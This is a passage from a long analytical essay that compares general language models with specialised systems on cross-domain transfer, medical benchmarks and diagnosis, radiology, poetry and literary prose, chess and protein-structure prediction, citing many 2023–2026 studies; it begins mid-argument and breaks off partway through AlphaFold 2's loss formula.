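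The experiment is good evidence that training in one domain can help in others and that the training method matters, but it is weaker evidence about how far the benefit extends. Science questions and logic puzzles require the same kind of careful reasoning as mathematics, so improvement there is less surprising than improvement at poetry would be. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and the benefit may grow or shrink with size.

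### Many training environments or many tools

Developers now make reinforcement learning environments for many domains. Each environment includes a set of tasks, the tools a model may use, and a way of scoring the result. A model might repair faulty programs in one environment and fill in spreadsheets in another. Someone sympathetic to Hanson could object that a model with a thousand separately trained skills is still his collection of many tools, even though the skills share one set of weights.

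The translation evidence gives this objection some support, since Tencent's extra training improved Hy-MT3 mainly in the languages it added. The o1-ioi experiment is also consistent with it, because OpenAI improved the model's programming by giving it more practice. If skill in every domain depends on someone building an environment for it, skill will stay shallow in domains without one.

The best reply is that the skills don't stay separate. Huan and colleagues gave some models practice only in mathematics, and those models still improved at other kinds of reasoning. By contrast, a chess program's evaluation rules don't help it play draughts. Engineers also contribute something different from what Hanson had in mind. They supply the problems and a way to check the answers, and the same learning method finds out how to solve them. People had to design o1-ioi's selection strategy step by step,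 but nobody at OpenAI wrote o3's checking routine. This second reply is weaker, because Hanson never said that people had to write all of a mind's content by hand.

The objection is more convincing about how well models do particular tasks than about how many tasks they can attempt. GPT-3 could already attempt dozens of language tasks in 2020, before developers had built environments like these, so the models' range came first from pretraining. Environments seem to be much of the reason models have since become so much better at programming and mathematics than at some other things.

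A direct test would give two copies of one pretrained model the same amount of reinforcement learning, but exclude every environment for one domain, such as law, from the second copy's training. If the second copy improved at law nearly as much as the first, the training would have built a general skill. If it hardly improved, Hanson's description would be closer to the truth. Only a few companies could run this test on the largest models, and they do not publish lists of the environments they use.

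## Medicine: exam questions, scans and patients

Medical advice is harder to check than a program or a proof, so researchers long relied on multiple-choice exam questions to test medical AI. A doctor's work also includes reading scans, prescribing treatment, keeping records and getting worried patients to describe their symptoms. General models are now very good at some of this work and unreliable at the rest.

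### Med-PaLM 2 against GPT-4

IBM needed new components to move Watson from quiz questions to medicine. Google instead retrained general language models. It made Med-PaLM from a version of PaLM, using examples that five clinicians prepared, and then made Med-PaLM 2 from PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tested whether OpenAI's general model GPT-4 could do better without any medical retraining. With the same five worked examples in every prompt, it scored 81.4%. The researchers then developed Medprompt, a method that changes only the prompts:

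1. GPT-4 answers a large set of practice questions, writing out its reasoning each time. The program keeps the reasoning only where the answer is correct.
2. When a new question arrives, a small separate model finds the five practice questions closest to it in meaning.
3. The program puts those five questions in the prompt, along with GPT-4's own reasoning and answers, and adds the new question.
4. GPT-4 answers five times, with the four choices in a different order each time. The most common answer wins.

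The shuffling matters because GPT-4 was slightly more likely to pick answers at certain positions in the list. If it tends to pick the first answer, shuffling spreads those mistakes over different answers, while an answer supported by good reasoning still tends to be picked whatever the order.

With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2%. The written reasoning added 3.4 percentage points, and choosing similar examples and shuffling the answer choices added 2.2 each. With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% using its own explanations and 83.8% using those that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2.

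Little in the method is specific to medicine. Nori and colleagues also tested it on eight other sets of exam questions, in subjects including law, accounting, philosophy and electrical engineering. It raised scores on these by an average of 7.3 points over a plain prompt, compared with 7.1 points in medicine.

This was a good result for general models, but Med-PaLM 2 was also a general model that had been retrained, so neither system was built for medicine from scratch. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 also differed in many ways besides medical training, and Medprompt still needed medical practice questions with known answers.

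### The contest in 2026

Doctors now use specialised AI products every day, including OpenEvidence, a language model trained on medical literature, and an AI version of UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. OpenEvidence's maker estimates that 40% of US physicians use it. In June 2026 Eric Oermann and colleagues at the hospital system NYU Langone published a comparison of both products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a news article in a medical journal, reports that the general models did better on all three measures.

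Two of the measures used 500 questions from MedQA and HealthBench, a test built from health conversations, with three AI models as judges. Peer reviewers objected that the answers might have been in the general models' training data, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a group of twelve rated each answer without knowing which system had written it.

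OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, citing contaminated tests and a conflict of interest, and UpToDate called the sample small and impossible to reproduce. OpenEvidence outperformed the general models in a later preprint, but the company had helped develop the data collection and paid the physician judges. The 100 real questions are better evidence than the exam scores or the preprint, but Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, thought the general models' fluency would have helped them with human judges.

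Comparing a specialised model with the general model it came from better isolates the value of medical training. *MedMeta* (2026) did this with MedGemma, a medical version of Google's open model Gemma. Both models wrote conclusions for meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. MedGemma did better when the models relied on memory, but its advantage largely disappeared when they were given source material. This suggests that the medical training had mainly added knowledge, which a general model can also get from its prompt.

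Retraining can even make a model worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of a small Llama model understood medical jargon less well than the original and was more overconfident about it. Medical models do sometimes outperform general ones. In *MEDSYN* (2026), a test of complex cases, medical models averaged 64.1% in cardiology and respiratory medicine, compared with 60.0% for the leading companies' general models.

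### Written diagnosis and advice

OpenAI built HealthBench to test models on something closer to medical practice than an exam. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. The model being tested writes the next reply in a conversation, and another model grades that reply against criteria physicians wrote for that conversation. For example, if someone reports a sudden, terrible headache, a criterion might reward a reply that tells them to go to hospital.

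OpenAI reports that scores rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 41.8% for o1 and 59.8% for o3. It also had physicians answer the questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in September 2024 physicians could still improve the models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians who worked unaided. But the models were inconsistent, and the survey reports that their worst-case performance was about a third lower.

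The newer HealthBench Professional uses clinicians' own questions, and about a third of its examples come from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians scored 43.7 on it, even with unlimited time and Internet access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical work, so OpenAI got a large gain from specialising the product around a general model.

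OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports another comparison, in which physicians wrote replies to typical health conversations, again with unlimited time and Internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 human and AI replies. It rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, above the human ones on measures including accuracy, communication and completeness.

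Microsoft also reports that its diagnostic tool, which simulates a panel of experts, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*).

OpenAI and Microsoft were testing their own products, and most doctors don't work by writing long replies to strangers. Still, the results are consistent with one another and with the NYU study's blind ratings. The leading general models answer written questions at least as well as a typical physician when the questions include the relevant facts.

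The models' scores vary widely across text-based medical tasks. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) ran 22 models on five medical tests and broke down the results of the ten best. On HealthBench Professional, the median score of those ten was 69.1 for communicating with patients, 59.1 for assessment and diagnosis, 53.0 for planning and carrying out treatment, and 47.0 for medical calculations. Their scores in psychiatry ranged from 23.0 to 70.2.

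Such differences don't prove that depth is uneven relative to human performance, because the treatment questions may have been harder for everyone. A human score for each category would settle this. *MentalHospital* (2026), which simulates psychiatric appointments, does include human experts. The best models received higher ratings than the experts for diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and choice of treatment (3.48 against 2.96). The experts were better at interviewing (4.25 against 3.72) because they gathered information more efficiently.

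### From advice to action

A doctor also has to find the relevant facts in a patient's records and act on them. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on real consultations in 21 specialties. The model works in a copy of a hospital record system. It might have to look up test results, calculate the patient's risk of a stroke, order a drug at the right dose and write a note explaining the plan. A task takes 27 tool calls on average and has about seven checkpoints, and the model must pass all of them.

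In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 28%. By November, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 62% in the InclusionMed tests.

This result would look better if each step were scored separately. Fable 5.1 passed about 91% of the individual checkpoints, but under all-or-nothing scoring, a model fails a seven-step task if it misses any one step. The strict standard is still reasonable, since a correct diagnosis followed by the wrong dose can harm the patient. Across the ten best models, the median failure rate was 12.8% for checkpoints that tested clinical reasoning and 17.4% for those that tested actions such as placing an order.

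Models did much worse at administration. One of the InclusionMed tests covers 75 cases from the business side of American healthcare, such as getting an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. The best models completed 25%. GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest on medical reasoning, completed 16%.

### Reading scans

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans for *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Each case had a single correct diagnosis that an expert could reach from the image alone. Four radiologists, four trainees and five general models each gave one diagnosis per case, and each model took the test three times. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point.

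| Reader | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83 |
| Radiology trainees | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 |
| o3 | 23 |
| Grok-4 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 |

Making GPT-5 reason for longer hardly changed its score, which suggests that its errors came more from perception than from reasoning. *ABRA* (2026), a radiology test, separates the two more clearly. Models had to operate the software that radiologists use to view scans, and mark abnormalities in it. When given the correct findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the marking task every time and GPT-5.4 did so 98% of the time. When the models had to find the abnormalities themselves, their success rates fell to 2% and 3%.

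General models have improved since Datta and colleagues' test. In November 2025 Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same 50 cases, higher than the trainees (Singh, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). A second version of the test has 200 cases and accepts "I don't know" as an answer. Many of the 16 models still gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence (The Decoder, *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*).

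Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases with the patients' own images. They concluded that the models "stop reading an image at the first finding". They had chosen cases with features known to mislead AI, so the test doesn't measure how often this failure happens in ordinary practice.

Specialised models have stayed ahead of general ones for longer in medical imaging than in written medicine. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the maker of the radiology model Harrison.Rad 1, describes a test in which radiologists at three hospitals compared draft reports from several systems. Every radiologist preferred Harrison.Rad 1, choosing it between 39% and 67% of the time and Gemini 2.5 less than 10% of the time. But Gemini 2.5 is an old model, and it invented findings less often than two other specialised systems. MedGemma,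 a medical model, also beat much larger general models on medical images, as its makers report in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*.

Newer general models can do well on an unfamiliar visual task. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could tell if two scans of different types were correctly lined up. Guessing would get half the answers right. GPT-6 Astra got 91% right on pairs of MRI scans with no examples, and 96% after seeing one aligned pair and one misaligned pair. The same two examples raised the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna from 65% to 91%. A small version of MedGemma did no better than chance with or without the examples.

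Training data is one likely reason for the gap between text and images. Textbooks and journals repeatedly describe diseases in words, while most scans are in private hospital archives. Progress on scans is also easy to miss because common tests seldom include them. Of the 1,034 tasks in the InclusionMed tests, only two required the model to look at an image.

### When members of the public ask

A model that can give the right answer helps patients only if they can get that answer from it and recognise it as right. In the randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how often people fail to do this.

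Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each up to two scenarios to treat as their own. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

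The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people who used a model. People who used a model were also no better than the control group at choosing what to do. They chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

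The models caused some of these failures. Even when given all the facts, they often recommended the wrong course of action. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Other failures came from how people used the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important information. Participants also chose among the models' suggestions only slightly better than at random. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 39% of the conditions in participants' final answers were correct.

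Patients don't know which symptoms matter, and finding out is part of a doctor's job. The drop between the first and second rows of the table is therefore partly due to the models' weakness at interviewing, which also appeared in the psychiatric simulation. The drop between the second and third rows has more to do with communication and trust, and even doctors are prone to it. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians with a language model did only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

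This experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. OpenAI's physician panel found that physicians, in their written replies, failed to ask for needed context more often than GPT-5.5 Instant did. But in the InclusionMed analysis, gathering information was the weakest of eight skills for seven of the ten leading models.

In a small study in *The Lancet*, 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment, while doctors monitored the conversations. The chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the patients understood their condition better than they would have without the chatbot.

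Exam scores and simulations can't fill this gap. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but the scenarios they got right had no relationship to the ones real people got right.

### Whether skill at diagnosis brings the rest of the job

The medical evidence is consistent with Yudkowsky's bundling claim that human-level skill in a demanding job comes with the ability to learn many others. The models that match physicians at written diagnosis can also translate text and write programs, and Google made both Med-PaLM 2 and MedGemma by retraining general models.

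But a model that diagnoses as well as a doctor cannot necessarily do the rest of a doctor's work. By April 2025 OpenAI's models were outscoring physicians at written advice, but in August GPT-5 did worse than trainees at reading scans. That comparison is a little unfair, because most physicians are not radiologists and would struggle with those scans too. The failures at interviewing patients and completing routine tasks in their records are more telling, since nearly every practising doctor can do both. People acquire these skills together because medical schools and hospitals teach them together, whereas a model can learn one from text and lack the others.

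This counts against Yudkowsky's reasoning more than against the claim itself. He argued that every skill draws on the same set of mental parts, so a machine that can diagnose at an expert level should already have most of what it needs for neighbouring skills. But the claim is about whether a machine can learn other work, not whether it is already competent at it, and the models look better on that point. The best score on PhysicianBench rose from 46% to 62% in six months, and GPT-5.6 Luna became good at spotting misaligned scans after only two examples. The scan result is stronger evidence of learning, because developers may have raised PhysicianBench scores by training models on similar tasks.

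## Poetry and literary prose

Unlike a diagnosis, a poem can't be checked against a correct answer, and good readers disagree about which poems are good. *Poller* (2026), a study of whether language models can evaluate readings of poems, explains that automatic scoring copes badly with figurative language, rhythm and imagery, while human judges cost too much to use on a large scale. Developers therefore can't have a model practise on millions of reliably scored poems, as they can with programming problems. If models owe much of their depth to training on checkable answers, they should be weaker at literature, but whether they are depends largely on who is judging.

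### ChatGPT's imitations of famous poets

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT-3.5 write short poems in the style of ten poets: Chaucer, Shakespeare, Samuel Butler, Byron, Whitman, Dickinson, Eliot, Ginsberg, Plath and the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky. They kept the first five poems it produced for each poet, regardless of quality, and compared them with five real ones that were not extremely well known. Smithsonian magazine reports that 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one of the poets and five imitations. They did slightly worse than chance at telling the real poems from the imitations.

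In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and originality, and 230 of them then guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the answers from those 230 readers. The readers guessed correctly 47.3% of the time, and attributed 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human poems to a person. They rated the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 on average, and the human poems 4.18. For each extra point in a poem's rating, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to think a person had written it. They may have taken their enjoyment of a poem as a sign of a human author.

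Porter and Machery thought people preferred the AI poems partly because they were simpler. Readers complained more often that a human poem "doesn't make sense", whereas the AI poems clearly conveyed a single mood or theme. About 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year or less, so few were used to working out a difficult poem.

Davis (2024), a computer scientist, read all fifty imitations closely in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* and found that one copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, 42 used four-line stanzas, and nearly all had a regular beat, even when the poet was Whitman or Ginsberg, who are famous for free verse. One imitation of Dickinson starts with a bird coming down a walk, like a poem of hers in which the bird bites a worm in half and eats it raw. The imitation continues: "I watched it with a gentle talk, / And felt the world amass."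 Davis thought "amass" was arbitrary, and its only obvious purpose is to rhyme with "grass".

Davis showed that a simple rule based on stanza and rhyme could sort the poems with about 88% accuracy. People failed to tell them apart because they didn't know what to look for, not because the poems were alike. But Davis agreed that the AI poems were easier to enjoy, and thought it might be reasonable to prefer them.

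Ordinary readers and critics disagreed about poetry long before AI. Davis cites an experiment from the 1920s in which the critic I. A. Richards gave students thirteen poems without the authors' names. Many praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes, while a sonnet by John Donne was poorly received. A poem's appeal to people who seldom read poetry is therefore weak evidence of its literary depth.

Newer models have much more technical skill than ChatGPT-3.5. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) describes a ten-page rhyming poem about a haircut, written by Anthropic's Claude Fable, in which every word begins with "s". This is an extraordinary feat, but although a computer can check the first letter of every word, it can't check whether the poem is worth reading.

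### Trained writers as rivals and judges

In a harder test, reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers. Each set of instructions contained 20 passages by one author, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen in the new passage, which could be up to 450 words long.

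The researchers then made a specialised model for each of 30 living authors:

1. They bought the author's complete works and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage.
3. They retrained a copy of GPT-4o to write the original passage when given the description.

They left out the passages that the writers and models would later imitate. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage, with the paper's odds ratios converted to percentages where necessary.

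| Judges | Question | Prompted general models | Retrained GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

This experiment tests whether depth in writing requires specialisation. By the general readers' judgement it didn't, since they already thought the prompted models wrote better than the trained writers. But these readers hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted passages. Their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

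In the trained writers' judgement, the model lost clearly until it was specialised, and then won narrowly. Prompting it with 20 examples of an author's prose did not achieve this, although in medicine better prompts alone had allowed GPT-4 to overtake Med-PaLM 2.

The specialisation was slight, though. Retraining a model and generating a novel's length of text cost a median of $81 per author, and the models did no better for authors whose books provided more training text. More text should have helped if retraining worked mainly by teaching GPT-4o an author's style, so it seems more likely that retraining changed which of its existing abilities the model used. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the retrained models' passages. Before retraining, the trained writers tended to reject the passages that the detector scored as most likely to be AI-generated, partly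 because these contained more clichés. This effect almost disappeared after retraining.

The contest was not quite even, because the retrained models learned from an author's complete works, while the human writers received 20 passages. It also tested style much more than invention, since people had chosen the authors, and the models and writers all worked from an outline of what should happen. A novelist has to decide what is worth writing about and sustain it for hundreds of pages. Still, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed expert writers for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* and found that having preferred AI writing had shaken the writers' confidence in their own taste.

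### Blind comparisons in 2026

General readers continued to prefer AI writing, but by modest margins. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that more than 86,000 people took a *New York Times* quiz in March 2026, and 54% preferred the AI passages. Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer* reports that the AI chose each human passage as an example of strong writing and then wrote its own version, so it had a good passage to work from.

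In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) gave 1,498 adults a story written by either a human or ChatGPT. They told half of the readers that a human had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had. Readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but they also rated a story higher when they believed a human had written it. The AI stories' advantage was 6% for quality and 8% for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026).

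People may not buy the same writing they choose in a blind test. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published books, in which those with signs of AI writing sold less than the others. That could reflect readers' dislike of AI, but people who publish AI books may also put less work into them.

Readers who study literature are harder to please. For *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five Korean literature majors ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human poetry. First place earned two points and second place one, so the highest possible score was 80. Human poems averaged 48.8 and poems from GPT-5.2 averaged 26.2. But when the researchers guided GPT-5.2 towards formal features typical of human poems, its score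 rose to 45.0.

*Creating a digital poet* (2026) reports a longer attempt, in which experts spent seven months giving a language model feedback through prompts, without retraining it. Fifty humanities students and graduates then read its poems alongside some by well-known poets. They attributed 52% of the AI poems and 54% of the poets' work to a human, which is about what guessing would produce.

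Both studies tested whether poems seemed human, not whether they were good. They suggest that a general model can get much closer to human poetry without becoming a specialised one, but the model needed outside feedback on what was wrong with its first attempts.

### Rebuilding Auden's literature course

A trial in November 2026 distinguished a model's knowledge of literature from its taste unusually clearly. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about AI, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he describes asking it to recreate the poet W. H. Auden's 1941 literature course at the University of Michigan in a fun and engaging way that taught people about poetry. The course had 6,000 pages of reading and a final exam that a committee of students called "impossible and inhumane".

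Fable built a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works on Auden's list, along with what he wrote on the blackboard and the records he played. It annotated the poems with comments from his published scholarship. Mollick estimated that this would have taken people months. He checked the site himself and with other advanced AIs, and found no major errors.

But Mollick had to correct the model three times. The first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course with tests. Mollick told Fable to make something beautiful, and it produced a children's game in which the player had to ring bells. Later, when Mollick asked it to explain why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it wrote confident interpretations that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out, even though copies of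 the model had critiqued every word.

Mollick wondered whether the cause was a difference in taste, an unclear request or a weakness in the AI. An unclear request can't explain everything, because Mollick had asked for something fun and got a course with tests. The failure to consult Auden isn't really a matter of taste either, because the model had processed his criticism but didn't treat it as relevant. But this was one project with one client, and a human designer might also have needed three rounds of comments.

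### Two explanations for weak taste

Weak taste might be a limit of general models. On this view, a network that learns from text can recognise the features of admired writing but lacks the experience, such as sitting through a boring course, that lets a person notice when something is dull or false. The Auden trial fits this explanation, because Fable had nearly all the knowledge it needed and still misjudged what a visitor would enjoy.

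The other explanation is that post-training rewards the wrong thing. Suppose four people give two poems scores out of 7. All four give a pleasant, conventional poem a 4, while a strange one gets a 7 from one person and a 2 from each of the others. The conventional poem has the higher average, 4 compared with 3.25, so a model trained on average ratings learns to write more like it, even if the person who loved the strange poem is the best judge.

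Writers have noticed this blandness. Chakrabarty and colleagues quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". The poet Charles Bernstein, who uses language models to edit essays, describes a similar "bias toward neutrality and even-temperedness" in *The Shibboleth Machine* (2026).

Replacing human raters with AI ones could make the problem worse. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories about equally on most measures, but an AI judge strongly preferred the AI stories and gave every one a perfect score for originality and several other qualities. A model can't learn from a judge that gives all its attempts the same score. Developers may well use better judges, but they don't publish enough detail for outsiders to know.

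The retraining experiment favours the post-training explanation for style. A small amount of extra training removed habits that trained writers disliked, which would be surprising if a general model were incapable of good prose. But the retraining also supplied excellent new examples, and Chakrabarty and colleagues started from a model that had already been post-trained and didn't test how it wrote before that. Post-training is a less convincing explanation for the Auden trial, where the main problem was judging what the work needed.

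A better experiment would compare three versions of one pretrained model: one with no post-training, one trained on ordinary readers' ratings, and one trained on the ratings of experienced editors and poets. The version without post-training would need prompts written as text to continue, such as the opening pages of an anthology. Expert judges would compare the writing of all three with human writing, without knowing the source. If the version trained on expert ratings wrote much better than the one trained on ordinary readers' ratings, the rewards would be largely to blame for weak writing. If all three wrote equally badly, the limit would more probably lie in what the model had learned from text.

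The researchers could also have the experts rate only some kinds of work, perhaps just short stories, then ask the model for poems and a literature course. If those also improved, it would suggest that the model had acquired something like general taste. If only its stories improved, literary skill would look more like Hanson's collection of separate tools, with each form of writing needing its own teachers.

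## Chess, protein structure and robots: general models against the strongest specialised systems

Most of the specialised systems in medicine and translation were retrained language models. Engineers instead designed the best chess and protein programs around a single problem, and these are much harder for a general model to match. Specialised systems also led in robotics until the autumn of 2026, when general models began to overtake them.

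### Chess

Stockfish, a free program that volunteers maintain, is the strongest chess player in the world. It looks ahead through possible moves and uses a small neural network to score the positions it reaches. Suppose White is choosing between two moves. After the first, Black's replies lead to positions worth +0.2 and +0.5 to White. After the second, they lead to +2 and −3. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so the first move is worth +0.2 and the second −3, and Stockfish plays the first. Once it finds the −3 reply, it can skip the other replies to that move. According to the release notes for Stockfish 18, it searches over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware, more than twice as many as Deep Blue.

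Deep Blue's designers wrote its chess knowledge by hand, but Stockfish's developers removed the last of their handwritten scoring rules in 2023. They trained the network for the latest version, Stockfish 19, on hundreds of billions of positions scored by another program, Leela Chess Zero. Leela learned by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. So the best narrow system now learns its knowledge too, though it still learns only about chess.

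A language model reads a description of the position and writes a move, either immediately or after reasoning in text. It has no built-in search, so to look ahead it has to write out each line of play and keep track of where the pieces would be. As a result, it can examine only a tiny fraction of the positions that Stockfish does.

*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, one developer's ranking, estimates models' chess strength from their games against one another and against chess programs of known strength. Each model receives the current position, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. If it plays an illegal move it gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. The table shows some results from November 2026, with each model's reasoning setting in brackets.

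| Player | Released | Rating | Games | Legal on first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 27 | 99.2% |
| Random legal moves | – | 400 | 2,003 | 100% |
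| GPT-5.5 (high) | April 2026 | 378 | 38 | 97.2% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 204 | 86.9% |

These ratings are from the chess website Lichess, where ratings run higher than those of FIDE, the international chess federation. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to roughly 2130 on the FIDE scale, the level of a strong club player. It is based on only 13 games, so the model's true Lichess rating could plausibly be anywhere from 2038 to 2449.

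Stockfish has a rating of about 3650 on CCRL, a list that ranks chess programs. A player rated $d$ points below an opponent can expect to score, per game,

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. A gap of 1,500 points gives 0.00018, or about one point in 5,600 games. The ratings come from separate pools of players, so this is only a rough guide, but no plausible correction would make the contest close.

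The best models now rarely attempt illegal moves, but the chance of at least one grows over a game. A model whose first try is legal 99.5% of the time has an 18% chance of at least one illegal attempt in a 40-move game. At 97.2%, the chance is 68%. Some of these errors are just bad notation. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counted unreadable answers as illegal moves. Unreadable answers made up 14.4% of a Claude Opus model's answers but only 0.07% of GPT-5's with moderate reasoning.

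GPT-5.5 had the best score on PhysicianBench in May 2026, but its chess rating was about the same as that of a program that picks legal moves at random, and almost 1,000 points below that of o3, a model a year older. Random play is a very low standard, but language models have often struggled to beat it. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 50 models by their games against a random player, and estimated ratings against a chess engine only for some of the top reasoning models.

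Among the models in the ranking that move without reasoning first, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct still outplays every newer one. Chess skill therefore probably depends on how much chess a model saw in training and whether later training preserved what it learned, not simply on general ability.

The network design does not prevent general models from playing chess well. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a Llama language model that reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess, higher than about 90% of human grandmasters. Chess would also be easy for models to practise, since a computer can check every move and result. Developers probably have little reason to train general models for it, because Stockfish is free.

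The best general models now play chess well by human standards. Losing to Stockfish doesn't make them narrow, since every grandmaster loses to it too. But their skill developed late and unevenly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good general learner picks up each domain automatically.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 contest that used structures that laboratories had not yet published, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, which is close to the accuracy of an experiment.

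DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 known structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories around the world have filled over decades. The program also looks up related proteins in other species. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close in the folded protein. The network uses these patterns to estimate how each pair of amino acids is arranged, then calculates a position for every atom.

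Its main training loss measures errors in space:

$$L = \frac{1}{10}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{i,j}\,\min\left(10,\ \left\lVert \hat T_i^{-1}\hat x_j - T_i^{-1}x_j\right\rVert\right)$$

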